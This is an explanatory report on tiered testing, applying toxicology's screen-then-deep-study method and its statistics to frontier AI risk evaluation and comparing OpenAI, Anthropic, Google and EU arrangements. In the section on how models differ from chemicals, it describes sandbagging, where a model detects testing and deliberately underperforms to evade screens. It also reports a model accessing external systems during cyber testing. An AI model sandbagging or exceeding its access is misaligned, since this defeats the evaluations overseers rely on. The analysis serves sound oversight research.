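# Tiered testing of AI systems: cheap screens before costly confirmatory studies

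## Screens, deep studies and the terms used to judge them

Tiered testing is a method for finding the dangerous members of a large group when examining every member thoroughly would cost too much. Testers run a cheap test, the screen, on everything in scope, then run an expensive one, the deep study, only on what the screen flags. Each stage is a tier, and an escalation rule determines which screen results lead to a deep study. Chemical regulators have worked this way for decades. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) glossary gives the standard description of a *tiered approach*, in which assessors start with existing information or simple biological methods, move on to tests on cells, and use live animals only when necessary. Companies that develop AI models now do something similar when they check whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer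 networks. They run automated tests first, then have specialists probe some models by hand or run a trial with human participants.

In chemical testing, the problem is mostly the number of chemicals. The US National Research Council's *Toxicity Testing for Assessment of Environmental Agents* (2006) put the number in American commerce at about 82,000, with about 700 new ones each year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used its power to require tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. Long-term animal studies take years, and the government's National Toxicology Program had run them on fewer than 600 chemicals, according to *Bayesian Additive Adaptive Basis Tensor Product Models for Modeling High Dimensional Surfaces* (2017). Most of those studies came after significant public exposure to the chemicals.

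AI has far fewer systems to test but is short of people who can test them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that hiring alone won't fix the shortage, because few people have everything a good evaluator needs: deep knowledge of a field, judgement that can't be reduced to rules, familiarity with the ways AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests.

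The tests also differ enormously in price. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biosecurity research group SecureBio, estimates that a benchmark (a fixed set of automatically run tasks) costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, and much less to run on each new model. A well-powered uplift trial, which compares people working with an AI model to people working without it, costs millions. SecureBio thinks researchers might manage to repeat such a trial once a year, but new models come out much more often.

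### Battery, tiered and tailored testing

The National Research Council distinguishes three basic testing strategies. One is a battery, a fixed set of tests for every member of a group. The EPA's rules for new chemical pesticides on food crops mostly follow this strategy. The manufacturer must supply studies of acute poisoning, 90-day feeding, cancer, birth defects, mutation and more, regardless of the early results.

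In tiered testing, the results of one set of tests guide the next. The EPA uses this approach for microbial pesticides (living bacteria, fungi or viruses that control pests). The first tier uses short-term tests to check for toxicity, infection and disease. The second tier covers agents that proved toxic or infective without causing disease.

In tailored testing, testers choose studies based on what they already know or suspect about a substance: who will come into contact with it, what harm it might cause, and by what mechanism.

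Real programmes mix the three. The European Union's scheme of the time set a longer base list of tests for chemicals made in larger amounts, and results from that list could trigger further studies. A sensible programme for AI models will probably mix them too, with a short battery for every model, deeper tiers after it, and some tailoring for models with unusual training.

The National Research Council committee found four aims in tension, which is its reason for not giving everything the full battery of tests. Depth means the most accurate and relevant information. Breadth means data on the widest range of chemicals, life stages and endpoints (the particular effects that tests target or, for an AI model, particular abilities). The other two aims are animal welfare and saving money and time. A change that serves one aim often harms another. For example, the EPA had explored a study design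 that would expose animals from before birth to the age of three. The committee agreed that such studies would deepen knowledge of any one chemical, but expected them to cover only a small fraction of chemicals and thought they might even reduce the number tested.

For AI, the most important tension is between depth and breadth, because money and expert time are limited. An earlier Council committee, on developmental toxicity, illustrated how large the tradeoff can be by imagining four levels of testing. Quick assays on molecules and cells could cover 100,000 chemicals a year. Laboratories could run 1,000 to 10,000 tests a year on fruit flies, nematodes and zebrafish, hundreds on mice and rats, and about 10 detailed studies of mechanism. The capacity of the widest level was therefore 10,000 times that of the deepest. These figures were guesses about feasible capacity, and the scheme was not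 strictly tiered, since testing could begin at any level and a result at one level did not automatically trigger the next.

### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Users of a screen need to know how often it raises false alarms and misses real problems. In a hypothetical case, an agency screens 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous.

| | Truly dangerous | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
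| Screen flags | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Screen clears | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of tested systems that are dangerous, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous systems that the screen flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of safe systems that it clears, here 81 of 90, or 90%. The two dangerous systems in the bottom row are false negatives, and the nine safe systems in the top row are false positives.

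The positive predictive value is the share of flagged systems that really are dangerous, 8 of 17, or 47%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared systems that really are safe, 81 of 83, or 98%. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, warns that even researchers confuse predictive values with sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns of the table and show how well the test classifies systems already known to be dangerous or safe. Predictive values are calculated along the rows, for systems with a given test result, because the result is all that a person judging a new model has.

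More than half of the flagged models in the table are safe, which is one reason to keep preliminary screening signals separate from confirmed findings of risk. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), from an Amazon team working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, recommends this separation.

Predictive values change with prevalence. Suppose 30 of the 100 models are dangerous and the screen is unchanged. It flags 24 dangerous models and 7 safe ones, and clears 63 safe models and 6 dangerous ones. The positive predictive value rises to 77%, the negative predictive value falls to 91%, and the screen misses three times as many dangerous models as before. Something similar should happen as AI models improve, because more of them will reach any given capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which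 a developer's own framework requires stronger safeguards.

A high negative predictive value can also mean very little. Trevethan tabulates a test for carpal tunnel syndrome that detected only 5% of cases and still had a negative predictive value of 96%. These figures imply that about 4% of the sample had the condition, so a test that gave everyone a negative result would have had about the same negative predictive value.

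The primer *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as generally stable properties of a test. Trevethan is more cautious, since both depend on the sample and on the cut-off, the score at or above which testers flag a system. Both also depend on a reference standard, a more authoritative test whose result is treated as the true diagnosis. For AI models, the deep study has to serve as the reference standard, and few models have had such a study.

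### Ranking systems and clearing them

Whether a screen is good enough depends on its use. EPA's *High-Throughput Toxicology* describes a federal programme in which robots test about 10,000 chemicals and drugs for signs that they disturb biological pathways. Such screens are meant mainly to decide which chemicals go first into slower, traditional tests. In *Perspectives on Validation of High-Throughput Assays Supporting 21st Century Toxicity Testing*, Judson, Kavlock and colleagues (2013) set the fairly modest standard that the chemicals tested first should be "significantly enriched in positives" compared with the original population. They add that a chemical that screens negative will not necessarily be negative in the follow-up test.

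The invented screen above easily meets that standard. An agency with money for 17 deep studies would find 1.7 dangerous models on average if it picked at random, and 8 if it followed the screen. The two dangerous models that the screen missed would still be in the queue, and the agency would not have called them safe.

If the agency also uses the screen to clear models, the other 83 are released without further study, including two of the ten dangerous ones. The screen's negative predictive value is 98%, but this is less reassuring than it looks because 90% of the models were safe to begin with. Clearing models requires very high sensitivity because, as Trevethan argues, a negative result can rule out a condition only if the test almost never misses a real case.

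*Genetic testing for indeterminate thyroid cytology*, a review of tests for thyroid samples that doctors cannot classify under the microscope, sets a 90% minimum for ruling out cancer when 20 to 40% of cases are malignant. It accepts a negative predictive value of 94%, which would leave up to six cancers among every hundred cleared patients. That seems too lax for a model that might help someone cause a pandemic. SecureBio says more generally that a wrong all-clear does far more harm than a false alarm in this field.

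High sensitivity alone is easy to achieve, because a screen that flags every model will catch all the unsafe ones. One shoulder-pain test in Trevethan's table had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 7%. A screen with those figures would send 93% of safe models to a deep study and save little money.

Screens can arguably clear some AI models, because a model that clearly fails simplified tasks is unlikely to succeed at the real thing. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends tiered evaluation partly for this reason. The argument holds only if the screen is easier than the harmful act and testers have tried hard to get the model's best performance. It also becomes less useful as models improve, because a screen cannot clear a model that passes it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*,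 reports that Anthropic was in roughly this position by February 2026. Even after extensive testing, the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and it warned that clear rule-outs at the next capability threshold might soon become impossible.

A screen meant only to rank chemicals can, in practice, also clear some of them. Judson and colleagues acknowledge that many of the chemicals they want to rank will probably never undergo the standard animal tests. If a chemical goes untested because it ranked low, it has in effect been cleared, even though nobody chose the screen's sensitivity for that purpose.

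### The kinds of AI test, from cheap to costly

Zhang counts three main methods for testing whether people could misuse a model: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and uplift trials. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account by the British government's AI testing institute of its first year of work, treats automated agent tasks as a separate type within the automated group, which makes four. In rough order of cost:

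- Question benchmarks show whether a model has the knowledge to instruct or troubleshoot in a given field.
- Automated agent tasks show whether a model with software tools can carry out a job of many steps by itself, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system.
- Expert red-teaming shows how far a specialist can get with the model in open-ended use, and whether its safeguards hold.
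- Uplift trials show whether people do better with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.

The main advantage of cheap screens is breadth. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from 10 developers, although it tests which requests a model refuses, not what the model can do. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the research institute Epoch AI, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological-risk tests in Anthropic's published model reports, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI also considers benchmarks the only type of test that is easy to compare over time and between companies. However, UK AISI advises against making strong claims from automated tests alone, because they do not mirror real use.

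Red-teaming is closer to real use but also has gaps. UK AISI notes that testers usually try each scenario only once. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that the exercise typically stops once harmful content appears, without testing whether a user could act on it. Reports also rarely include a comparison with what the same person could do without AI.

An uplift trial supplies that comparison, and its results can differ sharply from predictions based on benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Although models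 of that period already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, 4 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 without it (6.6%).

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on benchmark tasks at a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The apparent danger therefore depended heavily on the type of test. But the laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. There were only nine completions in total, so the data fit anything from a fourfold reduction in success with AI to a 2.6-fold increase. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. The models date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

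### Where models differ from chemicals

Toxicologists can check a screen against many chemicals whose effects they already know, but AI evaluators have no comparable set of models known to be dangerous. If a screen caught ten dangerous models out of ten, its true sensitivity (the share of dangerous models it catches) could still be as low as 74%, because a screen with that sensitivity would catch all ten about one time in twenty.

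Each AI model has many versions. Counting them separately doesn't help much with the statistics, because closely related versions share most of their training, and a screen that misses one will probably miss the others. Having many versions also creates extra work. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that a model may change significantly in the 20 business days before release, so that the version outside evaluators tested is too different from the one released.

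A model's abilities can also grow after testing. UK AISI lists web search, links to other software, further training for a specific field and new agent frameworks as changes that may call for another round of tests. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's capability result as a lower bound, which someone with better tools or more computing power may exceed. Toxicology has a partial parallel in metabolism. The body can turn a harmless molecule into a harmful one, and Judson and colleagues note that many cell tests miss this. The parallel is only partial because toxicologists can study metabolism in advance, while nobody can test a model with software that doesn't exist yet.

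The last difference, which has no parallel in chemistry, is that a model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Researchers call this sandbagging. If dangerous models are more likely to sandbag than safe ones, the errors in the table are no longer random, and false negatives accumulate among the systems the screen is meant to find. Sensitivity measured on models performing at full ability would then overstate the screen's real sensitivity, and testers could not detect this from the screen's scores.

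## How AI developers and regulators arrange their tiers

The large AI developers publish safety frameworks, in which each company lists the dangerous abilities it looks for, the tests it will run, and the precautions it will take if a model has those abilities. Most frameworks include some form of tiered testing, though each company names the tiers differently. The frameworks differ most in their escalation rules. Few set a fixed score that automatically triggers a deep study. Usually a committee or an executive looks at the screen results and decides what to do.

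### The Frontier Model Forum's three assessments

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) comes closest to a shared description of practice. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report covers three kinds of assessment, which a developer can use in order of cost, starting with the cheapest and stopping once the evidence of safety is good enough.

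The cheapest test is a relative capability assessment, in which the developer runs the new model on benchmarks and compares its scores with those of a model it has already assessed. The new model passes if it is weaker across the board than a model that was safe without safeguards, or if it is about as strong as a model that was safe because of its safeguards and the developer gives it the same ones. The Frontier Model Forum expects this assessment to be enough for most models behind the frontier.

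If the new model is too strong for that comparison, the developer can try a bottleneck assessment. Experts first identify which missing skills currently stop people from causing severe harm. If they think novices fail to make biological weapons because they can't do the laboratory work, testers check whether the model can help novices complete laboratory procedures. If it can't, the bottleneck remains, however many people have access to the model. If it can, the developer may add safeguards as a precaution or test further.

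The most expensive option is a threat simulation assessment, in which people work through a large part of an attack scenario in a safe form, some with the model and some without. The eight-week virus-construction trial described earlier resembles this. This kind of study doesn't depend on experts picking the right bottleneck, and it can also show whether proposed safeguards are adequate.

The cheaper assessments can take less time because they can rely on automated tests, but they require extra assumptions. A relative assessment assumes that benchmark scores reflect how dangerous a model is, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may match its predecessor on general tests while being better in a narrow, dangerous field. A bottleneck assessment assumes that the experts understand what is holding attackers back. If an attacker could hire a laboratory to do the difficult steps, a model's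 inability to teach those steps would be weak evidence that it is safe.

The Forum calls the sequence a conceptual framework. In practice, developers run different kinds of assessment in parallel or out of order. For example, a company might run an uplift trial to check whether its experts were right about the bottleneck, even if no screening result had triggered the trial.

### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

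Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) most clearly separates a screen from a deep study. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each category has two capability thresholds. Models that reach the High threshold need safeguards before release, and those that reach the Critical threshold also need them during development.

OpenAI runs every model in scope through its full set of *scalable evaluations*, which are automated tests on proxies, tasks that approximate the dangerous ability. Each test has a cut-off, which OpenAI calls an *indicative threshold*. OpenAI sets this score in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders.

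The group then has three options:

- It can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend the matching safeguards.
- It can conclude that the model has not crossed one and recommend no further action, if the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds.
- It can ask for a *deep dive*, such as expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an assessment by an outside organisation.

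The group asks for a deep dive when it needs more evidence; no score triggers one automatically. It may decide that a model is dangerous without one, based on the screen and other available evidence. It may also clear a model on the screen alone, which requires a screen with very high sensitivity. OpenAI says it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall" (other names for positive predictive value and sensitivity), but the framework sets no minimum for either.

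Deep dives also check the screen itself. OpenAI says that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less extra training, so it releases them more often and needs tests that can keep up. It plans "periodic deeper dives" to validate these automated tests. The framework doesn't specify how often the dives should happen, and a company with a release due every few weeks will always have a reason to postpone them.

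OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering its legal obligations in California and the European Union, states more explicitly that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a model that passes them hasn't necessarily reached it. When OpenAI has been unable to rule a threshold out, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it, which lets the company skip the deep study and go straight to safeguards. A false positive then leads to some unnecessary safeguards instead of months of expert work, which may well be preferable.

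OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so the executives who want to release a product choose the people who review it. The board can reverse a decision.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI was still using the old category names on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold, which it did in cybersecurity.

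### Anthropic's move from two-stage assessment to Risk Reports

Anthropic used to have the most mechanical escalation rule of any large developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, was the last edition to contain it. Under that policy, a preliminary assessment established whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

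- The model represented at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky fields. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the training method, so twice the computing power used twice as efficiently counts as fourfold.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated since the last comprehensive assessment.

A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided otherwise. A model that met either condition went on to a comprehensive assessment, where Anthropic had to make a positive case that the model was far enough from every capability threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether that case was sufficient.

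Anthropic compared each new model with the last one it had assessed, which may be several releases old, and this detail of the rule is worth copying. Suppose a company fully assesses one model and then releases a series, each with three times the effective compute of the one before. If it compares each model with its immediate predecessor, none reaches the fourfold trigger, and the fifth release has 243 times the effective compute of the assessed model. Comparing with the last assessed model would trigger a full assessment at the second release, which has nine times its effective compute.

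The time trigger was originally three months, and Anthropic once finished its evaluations three days late. Anthropic (2026) says on its page of policy updates that the delay improved the evaluations by giving staff time to get better performance out of the model. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and developing better methods. This is the same tension between breadth and depth that the National Research Council described, and it arose even though the company had only a handful of models to test.

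Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, replaced the whole arrangement. The current rules are in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and was still listed as the newest version on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models and some that it uses only internally. Not every new release gets its own report. Each report covers the models' abilities, the ways they could cause catastrophe, the safeguards in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

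Between reports, Anthropic must analyse a model separately in two cases. The first is the public release of a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. The second is a finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those already analysed, either through misalignment (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) or by automating research. In the second case, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis.

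Anthropic's main stated reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic now argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This argument doesn't explain why the testing rules also changed.

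For those, the policy says instead that AI is moving too fast for anyone to specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Two weeks before version 3.0 appeared, Anthropic had also reported that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than the company liked. It therefore published a report, whether or not the threshold applied, on the risk that the model might sabotage its users or developers. Risk Reports look like a general version of the same response, since a rule for deciding which models need a closer look is of little use once a screen can no longer clear new ones.

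Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of what replaced the rule. Its case on misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Test results serve as evidence for such claims, and no single score is decisive.

The new system is better in that it covers models in internal use and no longer entirely exempts a model with three times the effective compute of its predecessor. But "significantly more capable" has no numerical threshold, and Anthropic alone decides whether a model qualifies. A reviewer with access to the company's data could have worked out whether a comprehensive assessment was due under the fourfold rule, but would find it harder to do so now.

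Outside checks are also limited. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve it if its case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research, or if the Trust requests one, which it has had the power to do since April 2026.

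### Google's checks on new versions

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), by contrast, every new frontier model has a *critical capability assessment* before its first external release, with no screen to decide whether it needs one. Google uses cheap tests mainly to decide which later versions of the model need another assessment. According to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), version 3.1 of the framework came out on 17 April 2026 and was still the newest in late September.

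After each round of further training on an existing model, Google carries out a *material capability change assessment*. Staff compare the new version's origin, size, input and output types, and general benchmark scores with those of the last version that had a critical capability assessment. They may also run lightweight versions of the danger tests. A new full assessment is necessary only if the version has meaningful new abilities or materially better performance *and* Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

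The second condition leaves a lot to judgement. It makes sense if, say, a model has become much better at writing poetry. But a general improvement in reasoning could affect every risk category at once, and the staff who decide that it doesn't matter will have seen only benchmark scores and perhaps a few lightweight tests.

The full assessment centres on *early warning evaluations*, which measure how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level, Google's name for a capability threshold. Below each level is an *alert threshold*, which should flag a model that might reach the level before its next full assessment. For example, if scores on an evaluation rise by 4 points a month and Google tests every three months, the alert threshold would have to be at least 12 points below the critical level. If it were only 5 points below, a model could go from below the alert threshold to past the critical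 level between two tests. Google allows itself to test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses it more closely, with internal and external experts as needed, and then prepares a response plan. The plan usually centres on safeguards, but if the analysis shows that the model is still far from the critical level, Google may instead adjust the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test has turned out easier than its designers expected. But a company under pressure to release could keep raising the threshold each time a model reaches it, so each change should come with evidence from something other than that test.

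Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower than the critical levels and cover harm that is significant but not severe. So far Google has defined one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that are good at stealth and at understanding their own situation.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Those that sign it write their own safety framework, and OpenAI's governance document is the public summary of one.

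Under the Code, a developer completes a full risk assessment before putting a model on the European market. At other times it runs lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated tests, that don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. The developer sets trigger points for these in advance. The Code suggests basing them on factors such as elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, the computing power it uses to produce answers, and the tools it can operate. If the results, or incidents in real use, suggest a problem, the developer has to investigate further.

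The Code also allows a lighter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has normally been through the full process already. For each risk, the developer must meet three conditions:

- It can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
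- It knows of no differences in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

This is the Frontier Model Forum's relative capability assessment with stricter conditions. The developer must also know the reference model well, so in practice it usually has to be one of the developer's own. The main saving is not having to bring in independent external evaluators. In all cases the developer itself decides whether the risk is acceptable and reports to the EU's AI Office, which doesn't have to approve the model before release.

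### Which models enter the screen

A screen can flag only the models it tests. The rules that decide which models to test therefore act as an earlier, even cheaper tier. Their mistakes are harder to spot because an untested model has no results to question.

Laws mostly sort models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, though regulators can also designate models below that threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at 10^26, including calculations used for later fine-tuning. Compute thresholds are useful because a developer knows before training starts whether a model will exceed them. But compute is a poor guide to danger when training methods keep improving, because each improvement lets a model reach the same abilities with less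 compute.

Compute thresholds can miss distilled models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, so the small model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. A company could distil a model trained with 10^26 calculations into one that needed 10^24, which is well below both thresholds.

The companies' own frameworks rely more on ability than on compute. OpenAI's covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model meant for external release, and any AI agent used only internally that substantially advances the frontier. Rijo reports that Google defines a frontier model as one whose general abilities come near or exceed those of other Google models, and counts all versions from the same foundational training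 run as one model.

That last rule makes post-training important. Developers now get much of their progress from it, so two versions that share a foundational run can differ greatly in ability. Google therefore relies heavily on its change assessments to detect when an old model has in effect become a new one.

Under OpenAI's framework, if a model didn't cross a High threshold, versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from it ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that their capability has increased significantly. This exemption makes sense in most cases, because a compressed copy of a safe model is very likely to be safe. But the framework also brings a distilled model or incremental update back into scope if its capability rises "unexpectedly". Someone has to measure the model to find that out, and the exemption removes the main occasion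 for doing so. A short automated test of every derived model, like Google's change assessment, would close this gap with little extra work.

Changing a product can also reopen an assessment, even if the underlying model stays the same. OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which let anyone run and modify it), and adding significant new features. Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

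### The o3-pro dispute

An entry rule can determine whether a release gets its own system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. In June 2025, OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of o3 that spent more computing time on each answer. o3 was a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI published no separate system card for o3-pro and referred readers to the o3 card, saying the underlying model was the same. Critics objected that OpenAI had released a more capable system without evaluating its safety separately.

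Both sides can cite the *Preparedness Framework*, which was then two months old. It commits OpenAI to testing models at their highest-capability settings and with the best available supporting software. If OpenAI had tested o3 that way, with as much computing time as o3-pro would use, the existing results already covered o3-pro. The framework's commitment to publish results also covers only "major deployments", and a slower, more careful mode of an existing model arguably isn't one.

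The critics could point out that OpenAI offered o3-pro only because it gave better answers. A significant change in deployment conditions counts as a new covered deployment if it makes the existing report "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI had also just written that it was "on the cusp" of systems able to do new science, and that such systems would soon be capable of creating a meaningful risk of severe harm. Even a modest gain could push a model that close to a threshold past it.

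The critics had a stronger case that OpenAI had disclosed too little than that o3-pro was dangerous. o3-pro probably belonged in the same risk category as o3, but outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had tested o3 at equivalent settings, had tested o3-pro and kept the results to itself, or had done neither. OpenAI could have settled this in a few sentences by naming the model whose results it was relying on, the settings it had used in those tests, and its reason for thinking that the extra computing time made no difference. Any programme that exempts models from screening should publish at least that much for each exemption. Under the EU Code, a developer that had chosen computing power per answer as a trigger point would have had to run a lighter-touch evaluation, but developers choose their own trigger points.

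### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What enters | First tier | What leads to deeper study | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, April 2025 | Frontier models, as each developer defines them | Benchmark comparison with an assessed model | The comparison can't show that the model is safe | Each developer |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold | Automated tests with preset cut-offs | Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence | Chief executive or a designate; board can reverse |
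| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 (replaced) | New models, and existing ones as needed | Preliminary assessment | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | All public models and some internal ones | No fixed screen; Risk Report every 3–6 months | A "significantly more capable" public model, or an internal one with significantly greater risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and Trust |
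| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | New frontier models and their later versions | Full assessment for new models; change assessment for later versions | A material change that could undermine the case for accepting the risk, or an alert threshold | Google's internal governance bodies |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Full assessment before market entry; lighter-touch tests at other times | Test results or incidents that suggest a problem | The developer, which reports to the AI Office |

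## Choosing which hazards the screen looks for

A screen has a separate sensitivity for each hazard. One that catches 95% of the models able to help with a biological weapon may catch none of the models that do some other kind of damage, wherever testers set the cut-off. Testers therefore need to choose the hazards before they make any other design decision. The usual worry is that a rough screen will miss the risks that matter most.

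Toxicologists have documented many such misses, which mostly have one of three causes. Either no test in any tier covered the endpoint, a deep study covered it but was never triggered, or a test covered it but used the wrong species, life stage or form of the chemical. The cases below are more useful for learning how screens fail than how often, because scientists investigated them only after the damage had become obvious.

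### Endpoints that no test covered

Diclofenac is a common human painkiller that farmers in South Asia also gave to cattle. Safety assessments of livestock drugs focused on the treated animals and on people who consume their meat or milk, but in India and Pakistan vultures ate many of the carcasses. In *Diclofenac Residues as the Cause of Vulture Population Decline in Pakistan*, Oaks and colleagues (2004) tested the kidneys of dead vultures and found the drug in all 25 that had died of kidney failure with gout and in none of the 13 that had died of other causes. They then reproduced the disease by feeding captive vultures meat from treated livestock. By then, one of the region's most common birds of prey had declined by more than 95% in places.

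Green and colleagues (2004) calculated in *Diclofenac Poisoning as a Cause of Vulture Population Declines Across the Indian Subcontinent* that lethal diclofenac residues in fewer than one carcass in a hundred could explain the collapse in vulture numbers, because many birds feed on each carcass and each bird visits many carcasses.

The loss of the vultures also harmed people. Carcasses were left to rot, polluting water and feeding packs of stray dogs. *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) compared Indian districts that had been good vulture habitat with districts that hadn't, and estimated about 500,000 extra human deaths between 2000 and 2005. The estimate assumes that death rates in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, so it is uncertain, but even a tenth as many deaths would be a disaster. A cheap test on a few captive vultures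 would have revealed the danger. Nobody ran one before the collapse because nobody had thought that a painkiller given to cows could lead to human deaths.

Neonicotinoid insecticides are a less clear-cut case. The standard first-tier test for bees counts how many adult honeybees die within a few days of a dose. It flagged neonicotinoids as hazardous because they are very poisonous to honeybees, but it could not measure slower harm at doses too low to kill. *Neonicotinoid Pesticide Reduces Bumble Bee Colony Growth and Queen Production* (Whitehorn et al., 2012) reports that bumblebee colonies fed realistic doses for two weeks, then left to forage outdoors, produced 85% fewer new queens than untreated colonies. Since only new queens survive the winter, most of the loss would appear the following year.

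More testing on honeybees might not have helped. *Seed Coating with a Neonicotinoid Insecticide Negatively Affects Wild Bees* (Rundlöf et al., 2015) compared Swedish fields of treated and untreated oilseed rape. The treated fields had fewer wild bees and their bumblebee colonies grew less, but honeybee colonies showed no significant effect. A regulator who escalated to a full field trial but tested only honeybees, the usual test species, could have cleared the product.

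### A deep study that nothing triggered

Some chemicals damage the developing brain. The standard animal study for this doses pregnant rats and follows their young into adulthood, checking movement, learning and brain structure. Each chemical tested requires roughly a thousand pups and costs about a million dollars, so regulators treat the study as confirmatory. For a pesticide, the EPA asks for one only if other evidence suggests this kind of harm, such as nerve damage in adult animals or a resemblance to a known neurotoxin. For ordinary industrial chemicals, US law has never routinely required the study.

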